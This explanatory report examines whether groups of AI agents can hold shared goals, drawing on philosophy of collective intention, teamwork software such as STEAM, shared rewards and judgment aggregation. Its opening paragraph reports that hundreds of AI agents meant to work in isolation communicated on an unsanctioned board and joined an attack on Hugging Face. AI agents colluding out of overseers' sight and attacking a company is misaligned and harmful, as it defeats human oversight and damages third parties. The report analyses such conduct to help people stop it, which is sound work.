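# Whether groups of AI agents can have shared goals, and how a group's preferences are inferred

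## What it means for a group to have a goal

A group goal is an aim that people ascribe to several agents together, such as a union's aim of higher pay or a company's aim of entering a new market. Philosophers study such goals under the headings of shared agency and collective intentionality, and until recently the agents they considered were nearly all human. Whether artificial agents can want something together became a practical question in July 2026. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board that month, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone trying to stop such a group needs to know what sort of goal it has, because cutting off communication breaks up a common plan but does little about several hundred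 agents who each have the same idea.

An agent is a system whose actions an observer can predict by treating it as pursuing goals in the light of information. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working from), and many instances can run from the same model. A preference is a ranking of outcomes: an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. A utility function U gives each outcome o a number, so that an observer can describe the agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), its expected utility is

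EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes.

Someone might assign a clean kitchen a utility of 10 and a dirty one 0. She thinks the kitchen has a 90 percent chance of ending up clean if she washes up now and a 40 percent chance if she waits for her flatmate. Washing up has an expected utility of 9 and waiting has 4, so she washes up. A fuller function would also count the effort of washing up. The same formula can be applied to groups. Anyone can write down a utility function for a household, but the hard part is explaining what would make that function the household's own.

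### Three senses of a shared goal

Ana and Ben share a flat, and the sink is full of dirty dishes. If each separately wants the dishes clean, with no commitment to the other, they have parallel goals. Ana would be just as pleased if a visitor washed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* compares this weak kind of sharing to two people each having a quarter in their pocket, as opposed to having one quarter between them.

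Ana and Ben have a joint goal if they intend to get the dishes done together and their intentions depend on one another. Ben dries because Ana is washing, and he would ask why if she stopped.

Suppose the flat belongs to a housing co-operative with forty members, a rulebook and an elected committee, which aims to pass its yearly hygiene inspection. Ana and Ben wash up because they are on the rota, and neither thinks about the inspection. Passing it is a group-level goal, a goal ascribed to the group as one agent, which need not be the goal of any member. *Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a larger example in which the United States funds physics to win the space race, and a graduate student who lives on the money does rocket research with no interest in the race.

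Matching preferences do not determine which of these cases applies. Ana and Ben could have identical utility functions and never do anything together. Conversely, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

What a group wants can differ from what all or most of its members want. Anthony Quinton held a view that roughly equates the two. Margaret Gilbert, who named such accounts "summative", collected counterexamples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews for the parallel case of belief. Every member of a philosophy department might privately think that eating meat is wrong but keep quiet for fear of colleagues, and few people would then say that the department thinks so. Requiring that members also know one another's opinions does not fix the account. A company may appoint the same people to a dress-code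 committee and a telephone-system committee. They all know that they all disapprove of spandex at work, yet only the dress-code committee has a view on it. A group can also take a position that none of its members personally favours, as when politicians pass a ban under pressure from voters. The first two cases apply directly to AI. A thousand instances of one model may give the same answer to a question without that answer being the position of any group.

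### What a joint goal requires of its members

In an example from John Searle, people scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing an outdoor piece might make the same movements. Searle located the difference in the participants' intentions. Each dancer has a "we-intention" ("we are doing this") and derives her own part from it. He argued that no set of individual intentions amounts to a we-intention, even with beliefs about the other people added. In another of his examples, business-school graduates who have all read Adam Smith each pursue their own profit, believing that this is their part in helping humanity. They have the individual intentions and the beliefs, but they are not acting together.

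Searle was criticizing an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had published in 1988. On their account, a member intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The graduates seem to meet these conditions. Requiring each member to intend her part in the *shared* activity as such would make the definition circular. Tuomela later developed an account of what he called the we-mode, in which members act on the group's reasons. This account, like Searle's, does not reduce the collective attitude to individual ones, but it also does not treat that attitude as primitive, which Searle's does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*. The rival legislators are a difficult case for the requirement that all participants share the group's reasons.

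Searle held that all intentionality is in individual brains and that the capacity for we-intentions is biologically primitive, so it is not obvious how a language model could have them. On his account, someone pushing a stalled car may have a we-intention even if the "helper" beside him is only stretching before a run, or is a hallucination. So even if an AI agent had a real we-intention, an observer could not tell from it whether a group exists. Tuomela and Miller's early conditions, which Searle criticized as too easy to meet, are easier for an AI agent to satisfy because they require only an intention about one's own part and some beliefs about the others.

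Michael Bratman's account supplies the relations between members that Searle left out. In its simpler form, two people share an intention to do J under three conditions:

1. Each of them intends that the two of them do J.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Two people's subplans mesh when they can carry out both. If Ana insists on one brand of detergent and Ben on another, and neither will give way, they do not share an intention to wash up. They can share that intention if Ana cares about the brand and Ben only about hot water. They must also be disposed to restore the mesh if it breaks down. Bratman picked these conditions because they explain the purpose of shared intentions, which is to coordinate what people do, keep individual plans compatible, and give people a framework for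 bargaining over who does what.

J. David Velleman raised a problem with the first condition. People can intend only what they think is theirs to decide, and if Ana alone decides that she and Ben will wash up, Ben has no say and the activity is hardly shared. Velleman's solution is for each person to form a conditional intention, "I will if you will", but critics reply that these intentions don't settle what happens, since both are consistent with neither person acting. Bratman answered that a person can intend something that depends on others if she can reasonably predict that they will do their part, much as she can intend to sunbathe this afternoon because the forecast is sunny.

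This account of joint goals is the easiest to apply to machines, because none of its three conditions mentions consciousness or biology. A program that keeps a plan, reads the plans of others and revises its own to fit arguably meets them. The "because of" requirement is the hardest to verify. Two agents whose plans fit by chance do not meet it, and a transcript of their successful work cannot show whether the fit was luck. An experimenter can test this by changing one agent's subplan halfway through and watching whether the other adjusts. A language-model agent also needs somewhere to keep its plan, such as a file or a long context, because an instance that starts afresh with every task has no intentions that last long enough to coordinate.

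Gilbert thinks that Bratman's conditions omit what people owe one another. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue cannot keep up, she has the right to rebuke him. Gilbert thinks this right comes from a joint commitment, which takes effect once everyone has openly expressed readiness and which no one can cancel alone. Expressing readiness can be as simple as "Want to X?" and "Sure", the example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*.

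Bratman agrees that such obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. In his example, two raiders sack a village together even though the diligent one has no moral claim on the lazy one's help. Gilbert replies that the obligation is non-moral and binds even partners who were coerced into joining. Many philosophers find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that Gilbert's account is circular, because expressing readiness to one another already seems to be something people do together.

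AI agents can show all the outward signs of a joint commitment by making offers, accepting them, and complaining when someone drops out. But we can't tell from a log of their messages whether one instance can owe another anything. A weaker version, in which members have commitments they may withdraw, is easier to test by observation. An observer can check whether agents announce that they are leaving, wait for the others to release them, or carry on with their part when quitting would serve their own task better.

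### When the group is itself an agent

All these philosophers explain how individuals act together, and Searle and Bratman both deny that joint action requires a group mind. In *Group Agency* (2011), Philip Pettit and Christian List defend the stronger claim that some groups are agents in their own right. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) distinguishes these groups from people who merely act jointly.

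Pettit begins with what any agent needs, which he calls purposive flexibility. An agent pursues its goals across varied circumstances, guided by representations that it forms of each one. Nobody would call a sunflower an agent, even though it reliably turns towards the sun. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table does count, because it registers each object's size, shape and position and adjusts its movements to suit.

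Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child act jointly in Bratman's sense. But according to Pettit, nothing about the group determines what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what such helpful individuals would have thought of. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for making plans, so there is a fact, within limits, about how it would respond to changed conditions, and that fact stays the same when its staff changes.

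A bond market fails the same test, because its traders buy and sell on their own account and have no procedure by which the market could form a plan, drop it or choose another way to the same end. Commentators say that the market "wants" lower deficits, and the phrase may help them predict prices. Any regularity in those prices comes from the combined effect of many traders pursuing parallel goals.

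The first of Pettit's five elements is purposive flexibility. The second is acquiescence, which means that members knowingly go along with the part the group assigns them and accept that others play theirs. Members can acquiesce without liking it. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still acquiesces, provided he foresees that his work contributes to what the group does. A beehive pursues goals much as a single animal does, but Pettit regards each bee's behaviour as more or less mechanical, with no discretion, so bees do not acquiesce in this sense.

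Pettit, following Thomas Hobbes, says that members acquiesce in a voice they authorise. In the simplest case, this is a spokesperson who sets out the group's aims and beliefs and tells members what to do. The group comes to have these aims and beliefs when the spokesperson states them, because the members have agreed to act accordingly. Pettit concedes that a group under one dictator may really be a single agent, the dictator, acting through the other members.

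Most groups instead have to construct a voice, the fourth element. Majority voting on each question is not enough, because consistent voters can produce inconsistent verdicts, a problem Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. The group therefore needs a way to check its verdicts against one another and revise them, and the revised verdict on a given question can differ from what most members think.

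The last element is a capacity for commitment. If a person says she intends to come and then stays at home, she can excuse herself by saying that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. A group that speaks through an authorised voice cannot use the first excuse, because that voice was never reporting on a mind it could misread. The group can also give up the second excuse by pledging to act, which makes contracts with it possible. Pettit notes that the first four elements might strictly be enough for agency, but that any group with them will also have this capacity.

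Pettit wrote about human groups, but his elements can also be used to classify AI systems. A program in which one controlling instance hands out tasks to others resembles the dictator with extra hands. An instance that receives a fragment of work without knowing that a larger project exists does not acquiesce in anything, so it is closer to the bee. A system of such instances could still have agency as a whole, since Pettit allows that a hive acts like an agent, but not the kind of agency that people have in companies. An instance that reads what others have posted, works out what they are attempting and takes on a share of it is much closer to the employee.

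### Firms, machines and the charge of fiction

List has compared organised groups with AI systems. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, List defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. The definition doesn't specify what the entity is made of, and List speaks of biological, social and electronic "hardware". In a firm, the three elements are its accounts and market reports, its targets, and the staff who carry out decisions. In an AI agent, they are its inputs and internal states, its objective, and tools such as a web browser or a command line. If a firm is an agent despite having no brain of its own, an AI system cannot be ruled out for lacking one. A group of AI agents would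 combine the two cases, as a social group whose members are electronic.

The parallel depends on the claim about firms, which many people reject. They consider "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to stay low" a useful fiction that is strictly false. Manuel Velasquez made this objection precise, as Fourie recounts, by arguing that individual people have intrinsic intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally reside in their conscious minds, while groups have only "as if" intentionality, either by analogy or because the law decides to treat them as having it. He held that actions always begin with members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes what its members intend.

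Velasquez has already allowed that the law may treat a thing as if it had intentions, so it is a weak reply to say, as defenders of group agents sometimes do, that courts literally hold companies responsible. Pettit replies that treating a group as an agent helps explain what it does. A group that reasons from its own past judgments will sometimes reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Someone who treated the group as an agent with its own beliefs would then predict its action correctly, unlike someone who knew only each member's opinion on that question.

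Critics can fairly reply that if a group stays consistent because every member intends it to, the members' intentions and the procedure they follow fully explain the outcome, without a group mind. Pettit's argument establishes that a group's attitude can differ from the sum of its members' attitudes on the same question, but not that it is independent of everything they think. Knowing that the two can differ is often enough for predicting what a group will do.

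Velasquez's objection also changes when the members are machines. A critic who doubts that a firm has intentions can attribute them to its employees instead, who undoubtedly have them. But if language models have only "as if" intentionality, attributing a group's intentions to its members raises the same doubt, and the group is no worse a candidate for having a goal than they are.

This is part of a broader dispute about what counts as an agent. What Luciano Floridi calls the standard view requires an agent to have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional actions. He instead treats agency as a matter of degree. The simplest agents interact with their surroundings, and more advanced ones also act autonomously and adapt. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, are stricter than either. They require an agent to mark its own boundaries,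 have norms set by the conditions of its own survival, and actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude on these grounds that current language models are not agents. Hans Bernhard Schmid holds that a real group mind would need plural self-awareness in each member, meaning a sense of "us" comparable to a person's sense of herself.

The definition of an agent given at the outset is based on prediction, so observers can apply it to a company, a hive or a set of programs without first settling what consciousness is. But it risks counting too many things as agents, as the bond market example shows. Pettit's question about the life raft helps guard against this by requiring the ascribed goal to predict what the group would do in circumstances unlike those in which people first observed it. A goal that passes this test is real enough to use in planning.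 Whether the group feels anything in pursuing it, or whether anyone is to blame, is a separate question.

### Members that are copies

Groups of AI agents differ from the human groups in the philosophical literature in ways that affect nearly every step above. Many members may be instances of one model. These instances share their training, and therefore most of their habits of response, so they will often do the same thing without communicating. Forty identical decisions on one evening would suggest coordination if people had made them, but forty instances may each be responding to the same prompt, just as the people in Searle's park each run for shelter from the same rain.

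Shared training may also make real joint goals easier to form. Bratman replied to Velleman that a person can intend something that depends on others if she can predict what they will do. An instance of a model can use its own dispositions to predict another instance unusually well. These predictions can still be wrong, because the two may have different contexts, and small differences in wording can lead the same model to different answers. Some theorists of human cooperation have proposed "team reasoning", in which each person asks what would be best for *us* and then does her part. If training disposed a model to reason this way, all its instances would do so, and they could converge on a plan that nobody had proposed.

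People usually bring goals to a group or acquire them there over time, whereas an AI agent often gets its goal in a one-sentence instruction from whoever deploys it. If an operator tells ten agents to finish a program together, the goal is the operator's, and the agents may contribute to it without having it themselves, as a graduate student might contribute to the space race. To learn whether the agents also hold the goal jointly, one has to look at what they do when the instruction gives no guidance, such as whether an agent helps another whose failure would not count against it, or how the agents divide up work that nobody assigned.

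It is also less clear who belongs to a group of AI agents. An instance may last only minutes, and a new copy may continue from its notes. Pettit requires a group agent to keep its attitudes when its members change, and a company does this with the help of records and defined roles. When instances are short-lived, nearly everything that persists has to be stored in the shared files and messages or in the model itself. An investigator can look for the group's goal in both places and can find a different goal in each.

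### Evidence for what a group wants

One way to find a group's preference is to ask the members for theirs and combine the answers with an aggregation rule, such as majority vote or a weighted average of utilities. This makes the preference explicit and checkable. But the result depends on the rule. As Gilbert's committees illustrate, one can also compute a ranking for any set of individuals, even if they do not form a group.

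Another way to identify a group's goal is to watch what the members do together and ask which goal would explain it. This doesn't require their cooperation, and it can reveal a group-level goal that no member would report. But the same behaviour usually fits several goals. As with the runners and the dancers, it may fit a team with one aim and a crowd with parallel aims equally well, unless the observer can see what happens when conditions change.

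The third source is the reasons agents state, both in messages to one another and in their chain of thought, the text a language model writes while reasoning before it acts or answers. Investigators of human groups rarely have such detailed records. Pettit's distinction between reporting an attitude and making it so helps determine how far to trust these statements. If someone authorised to speak for the group announces that it wants something, the announcement makes this true, as long as the members go along. A single agent that writes "we want this" in its private reasoning is at best reporting what the others want, and it may be wrong. The same words are stronger evidence of what the group wants once the other agents have read them and begun to act on them.

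## Software teams built to share a goal

Programmers who build a team of agents themselves can write a shared goal into every member's program, and anyone who reads the code can check what the members are committed to. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe describes doing this for simulated military helicopters at the University of Southern California, after an earlier version without explicit team goals kept breaking down.

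The helicopters flew in a commercial simulator for military training, in companies of up to eight. A separate program, or "pilot", controlled each one and chose its actions from a hierarchy of small plans. On a typical mission, the company flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts inspected the battle position. The others then flew forward, hid, came out to fire missiles, and went home together. The programmers had added coordination by hand, for instance with a plan that made a scout report once it finished.

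This was enough for two or three pilots. But as the companies grew and human experts designed harder missions, teamwork failed in some exercises in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. On another mission, only the scout reached the holding point, but it scouted anyway and then waited for a company that no longer existed. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned a long detour around it.

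Tambe traced these failures to each pilot's plans, which described only that pilot's activity. The whole company engaged the enemy together, but each program represented this as one pilot's task, so the commander's program could end the task while the others were still fighting. The programmers could add a special plan for each failure, but only after they had seen it happen.

### The joint persistent goal

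*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) illustrates what such pilots lack by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow the same rules, but only the drivers in a convoy are a team.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy requires more than each driver intending to do her part and all of them knowing this. Suppose A leads and B follows until B recognises the way home. If A realises he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up his intention to lead her there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The possibility alone causes trouble, even if both drivers are considerate. If B has to pull over with engine problems, A may conclude that she now knows her way and drive on.

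Their remedy starts from a single agent's persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that its reason q for pursuing p no longer holds. Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" does not make this definition work for a team. (People mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on without end.) One member may discover privately that p is impossible and stop wanting it before the team mutually believes that p is impossible.

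The definition therefore uses a weaker attitude. A member has p as a *weak goal* if it is working towards p in the ordinary way, or if it has concluded that p is already true or can never be true and wants everyone to believe this too. A team has a joint persistent goal p when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
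3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

A member who finds out that p is impossible may stop working towards it, but must then try to make this known to the others. Strictly, the team no longer has a joint goal at that point, because one member no longer wants p. The commitment to tell the others remains, however, and keeps the members coordinated until they all know. If members could quit as soon as mutual belief lapsed, any doubt about a partner would dissolve the team. Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational to carry on despite such doubts, because a member can count on the others to say so if the work has become pointless.

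The definition changes what happens in the case of the commander that flew home alone. Let p be the completion of the engagement, and suppose the commander concludes that the company cannot complete it. In the original program, this conclusion ended the commander's "engage" plan, and it went on to the next step, flying home. Under a joint persistent goal, the commander still stops pursuing p, but it acquires the goal of establishing a mutual belief that the engagement is over. It radios the others, they update their beliefs, and the company takes up its next goal, flying home, together. The result resembles Gilbert's ban on leaving unilaterally, although the definition does not include any obligation to the others.

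### SharedPlans and leaving without a word

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes teamwork without a separate attitude of joint intention. In its main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They have a SharedPlan if they mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner, which may be incomplete, if each has certain intentions about the other's work and the whole meal, and if there are individual or shared plans for the steps.

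Those intentions differ from an intention to do something oneself. Dan *intends to* make the lasagna, so he has to work out how. He also *intends that* Kate be able to make the appetizer. The second intention doesn't require him to plan her dish, but it rules out taking the only pan when she needs it and leads him to consider helping if she has trouble. Grosz and Kraus argue that such intentions, together with mutual beliefs, satisfy Bratman's conditions for shared activity.

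The two theories differ over what happens when someone quits. If Kate finds that she cannot make the appetizer but still intends that the dinner succeed, she has a reason to tell Dan, because telling him will probably help. If she no longer intends that they make dinner, the SharedPlan does not oblige her to tell him. Whether she does depends on her other intentions, such as wanting Dan to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus consider the joint persistent goal's duty to communicate too rigid, and point out that not everyone who opts out explains why.

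When an agent abandons a goal without trying to tell the others, what an observer can conclude depends on the choice of theory. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, the agent never had a joint persistent goal with the others. Under Grosz and Kraus's, it may have shared the plan fully until it left. Grosz and Kraus's account is closer to how people talk about one another, but Levesque and colleagues' gives an experimenter something definite to look for.

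### What STEAM changed

Tambe based his system, STEAM (a "Shell for TEAMwork"), on joint persistent goals and borrowed from SharedPlans where joint persistent goals were not enough. STEAM consists of about 300 general rules added to each pilot's program. Some of the pilot's plans become *team operators*, plans that a whole team or subteam carries out. Each pilot also keeps its own copy of a *team state*, a record of what the team mutually believes.

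To start a team operator, the leader broadcasts a request and the other pilots confirm in turn. The joint intention exists only once everyone has confirmed, so no pilot flies off early. To end an operator, a pilot has to update the team state. If a pilot privately believes there is a reason to stop and the team state doesn't include it, the rules give the pilot the goal of telling the others. For example, a pilot that spots tanks on the way home broadcasts that the current flight plan is over, instead of swerving on its own. It also sends the tanks' position and direction, which the company needs for the manoeuvre that follows.

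A crashed scout cannot fulfill its duty to report, so STEAM also records how a team operator depends on its members' roles. Waiting at the holding point requires both the scouts and the pilots who wait for them, so losing the only scout makes the operator unachievable. The company then forms a joint intention to repair the situation. A pilot or subteam that can do the missing job, and has no critical duty elsewhere, announces that it is taking over. If nobody can take over, the company goes home.

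Pilots do not negotiate over goals. A pilot that initially disagrees with the leader's choice of operator conforms to it. The team therefore gets its aims from a single leader, as in the simplest of Pettit's group agents, except that the programmers appointed this leader without the pilots' authorisation.

Reporting everything would swamp the radio, so each pilot weighs the cost of a message against the risk of silence. Let B be the team's benefit from ending an operator, Cc the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others do not already know the news, and Cmt the penalty if they act without it. Sending the message has an expected utility of B − Cc, and staying silent has B − τ·Cmt. A pilot should therefore send the message when

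τ · Cmt > Cc.

Suppose sending a message loses the team 2 points, and there is a 10 percent chance that the others have missed something. If missing a routine waypoint would lose the team 5 points, the expected loss from silence is 0.5 and the pilot stays quiet. If missing a column of tanks would lose it 100 points, the expected loss is 10 and the pilot speaks. These numbers are illustrative; STEAM itself used estimates of "low", "medium" and "high".

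STEAM teams took part in about ten military exercises, and the human pilots who designed the missions gave them favourable evaluations. In benchmark runs, the new software pilots avoided almost all the earlier failures. A second domain, where escorts protected transport helicopters in teams of up to sixteen, needed no new coordination rules. A simulated football team could reuse only 38 percent of the rules, partly because its players often failed to recognise what their teammates were doing.

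Tambe also tested three messaging policies on companies of four pilots under six sets of conditions. "Balanced" pilots followed the formula, "cautious" ones reported everything, and "reckless" ones sent messages only when the stakes were high. The balanced and cautious companies completed the mission every time, but the cautious pilots sent ten to twenty times as many messages. The reckless company got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. In a transport mission, by contrast, reckless pilots succeeded with one or two messages, until Tambe made the transports arrive late.

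These experiments compare ways of communicating within STEAM, so they are better evidence about communication than about STEAM's advantage over hand-written plans. Tambe argues for that advantage by pointing out that known failures disappeared and by estimating that reproducing STEAM's selective communication by hand could have taken hundreds of special plans. Still, anyone can trace in the rules why the failures disappeared, which is unusually direct evidence that a shared goal, not luck, kept the company together.

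### Messages that may not arrive

A joint persistent goal requires mutual belief, and there is a standard argument that agents cannot reach mutual belief by exchanging messages that may get lost. Suppose the commander radios that the engagement is over. A second pilot hears this, but the commander can't be sure the message arrived, so the second pilot confirms. The second pilot can't be sure the confirmation arrived either, so the commander has to acknowledge it. Each message that gets through adds a level of "she knows that he knows", but mutual belief requires every level at once. On a strict reading, pilots with unreliable radios can never establish a joint persistent goal this way. Bratman's requirement of common knowledge faces the same difficulty.

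Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need. They also suggest a partial solution, which is to include an expiry time in the escape clause q. If A and B have agreed to end their convoy at six o'clock and both have reliable clocks, they will both know it has ended without exchanging a message. But an expiry time doesn't help them share news that arrives at half past five, and they still needed mutual belief to make the original agreement.

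In STEAM, the leader repeats a request if nobody replies in time, and each pilot commits to *attain* mutual belief, a commitment it can keep without ever fully succeeding. If a radio loses one message in ten, independently each time, the probability that at least one of three attempts gets through is 99.9 percent. This is enough for most missions, although Tambe describes the general problem as unsolved. If we accept this approach, the joint goal becomes a matter of degree, with no exact point at which a company's beliefs are mutual enough. An observer then has to ask how much the remaining doubt affects what the pilots do.

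### Sharing a reward

Designers can also build in a shared goal by giving all the agents the same utility function. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) define a team this way in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. A single reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state of the world s and combination of actions a, and every member prefers higher numbers and has no private goals. The definition doesn't mention joint commitment or mutual belief, which Pynadath and Tambe treat as worth having only to the extent that they raise the team's expected reward.

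This lets them measure the value of mutual belief. When they analysed STEAM within their framework, they found that it tends to communicate more than necessary in a significant range of situations. They also derived a coordination method that achieves a higher team reward but takes more computation. Finding the best behaviour for a team is intractable in general. Free communication lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, which is still hard. Their model assumes that messages arrive instantly and correctly, so it does not solve the problem of lost messages.

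A common reward also causes trouble when agents have to learn what to do. If a hundred agents change their behaviour at once and each receives only the group's total score, none can easily tell whether its own change helped. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, examine rewards that avoid this. One of them, now usually called a difference reward, is the group's score minus the score it would have had without agent i:

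Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i).

Here z is the combination of all the agents' moves and G is the group's score. In practice, "without i" means replacing agent i's move with a fixed default, such as doing nothing.

Imagine three drones, A, B and C, that photograph three sites. The group gets 10 points for the north site, 6 for the south and 4 for the east. A second drone at the same site adds no points.

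| A's site | B's site | C's site | Group score G | Score without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | South | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| East | North | South | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| East | North | North | 14 | 10 | 4 |

In the first row, A duplicates B's work and earns nothing. When A moves east, both the group's score and A's reward rise by 4. In the last row, C makes a mistake as A moves east. A's difference reward is still 4, but the group's score is 14, below the original 16, so a drone that received only the group's score would have learned that going east was a bad idea.

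The difference reward is aligned with the group's score because the subtracted term does not depend on what A does. If the other drones' moves stay fixed, any change in A's move changes its reward and the group's score by the same amount. This does not guarantee the best joint result. If a crate worth 20 points takes two drones to lift and all three are idle, none can raise its reward by lifting alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, so the drones may stay idle. A joint commitment to lift the crate would solve this.

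Tumer and Wolpert tested such rewards on the problem of choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 agents, those rewarded with the group's score learned poorly. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average score over all the moves an agent could have made. With 1,000 agents, this variant did up to twenty times better than a simple search. The version with a fixed default did not benefit from more devices in the same way.

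Each agent in these experiments kept a record of its own past choices and the reward that followed each one. It used this record to estimate the reward for including its device and for leaving it out, and chose between the two based on those estimates. The record did not include what the other agents had done or what the group was meant to achieve. The group-level goal of making the errors cancel was in the designers' formula for the rewards. A STEAM pilot, by contrast, has a record of the team's goal and can use it to work out what to do when the scout is gone. Aligned rewards are therefore no evidence that the members have a joint goal, even when the group reliably achieves what its designers wanted.

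### Cohesive groups and goals written in prompts

More recent work in logic also separates acting together from knowing that one does. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, explains what a group does by who helps whom. Write Eᵢφ for "agent i brings about φ" and Aⱼφ for "agent j tries to bring about φ". Agent i successfully assists j when

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) and Aⱼφ.

Agent i assists agent j in bringing about φ when j tries to bring it about and i ensures that φ happens if j tries. The links of assistance within a group form a *cohesion network*, which must include every member. The group cohesively brings about φ if the assistance in every link of some permitted network actually takes place. Three people lifting a piano might form a network in which each assists the other two. In Charles Schulz's *Peanuts* cartoons, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown and pulls it away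 when he tries to kick it. She does not ensure that he kicks the ball if he tries, so the pair do not bring about the kick.

For Troquard, a group's action is directed at a goal, but the group need not be collectively aware of it. The requirement is even weaker in his most permissive networks, where one member of a pair need only assist the other. If Lucy held the ball properly, she and the kicker would bring about the kick together under his formula, even if she were not trying to bring it about herself. Troquard defines a group's *attempt* as an attempt by every member, though he concedes that this is arguably too simple. In this report's terms, such an attempt amounts to parallel goals. The logic is more useful for deciding who contributed to a result than for finding out what a group wanted, since an observer must already have judged what each agent was trying to do.

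In many current teams of language models, the shared goal is a sentence in a prompt. A developer might tell three instances to repair a program together and ask one to write code, another to review it and the third to run tests. All three then have the same p in their context. Whether they have a joint persistent goal depends on other facts, such as whether each instance was told that the others received the same instruction, and whether the goal survives when a long context is cut short. The developer can add a duty to report to the prompt, but this only makes reporting more likely, whereas STEAM's rules prevented a pilot from ending a team operator without updating the team state. Developers can also train models to work together, as OpenAI has done, but experiments are again needed to find out what the models learned.

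Levesque and colleagues' definition suggests such an experiment. The developer tells only the testing instance that the test server has shut down for good. If the instances have a joint persistent goal, the tester will try to tell the other two before doing anything else. If it stops without trying to tell them, the common instruction gave the three instances at most parallel goals. A report would be weaker evidence for a joint goal than silence would be against one, because developers train language models to mention problems to whoever is reading. The developer would have to check that the tester addresses its teammates, even when no user will see the message and sending it takes time the tester needs for its own task.

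## A panel of AI models that decides by vote

To avoid relying on one language model's judgment, a developer can put the same question to several models and count their answers. Unlike Tambe's helicopter pilots, the models don't need a common plan. They may never exchange a message. The view that the developer attributes to the panel is the result of a voting rule, and anyone can check it by recounting the votes. But when a panel votes on several connected questions, its verdicts can contradict one another even if each model's answers are consistent.

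Suppose a company asks three models whether to release a program. Each model judges three statements, "the tests are valid", "valid tests are enough for release" and "the program should be released". The company accepts no other ground for release, so a consistent model accepts the third statement if and only if it accepts the first two.

| | The tests are valid | Valid tests suffice for release | Release |
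|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Model 2 might think that the program also needs a security review, and Model 3 might have found a fault in the tests, so both have good reasons to oppose release. A different majority supports each premise, and only Model 1 belongs to both, so the panel accepts the two premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, and it is why Pettit thinks a group agent needs more than majority voting.

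The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem in courts. A defendant is liable if he had a valid contract and breached it. Two of three judges may find that the contract was valid, and two may find that he breached it, while only one finds both. The defendant wins if the court counts the judges' votes on the verdict, but loses if it counts their votes on each of the two grounds.

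### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the conjunction of the two, and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments also have these properties while meeting three conditions:

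- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- *Anonymity.* If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

On the panel of three models, "the tests are valid", "valid tests suffice for release" and "do not release" each receive two votes. Under anonymity, only the number of votes can matter, and under systematicity, the same number must have the same effect for each statement. The panel must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it opposes a release that its own premises support. If it rejects them, completeness commits it to saying that the tests are invalid, that valid tests would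 not be enough, and that the company should release the program anyway. Under universal domain, the company cannot refuse to accept this combination of votes.

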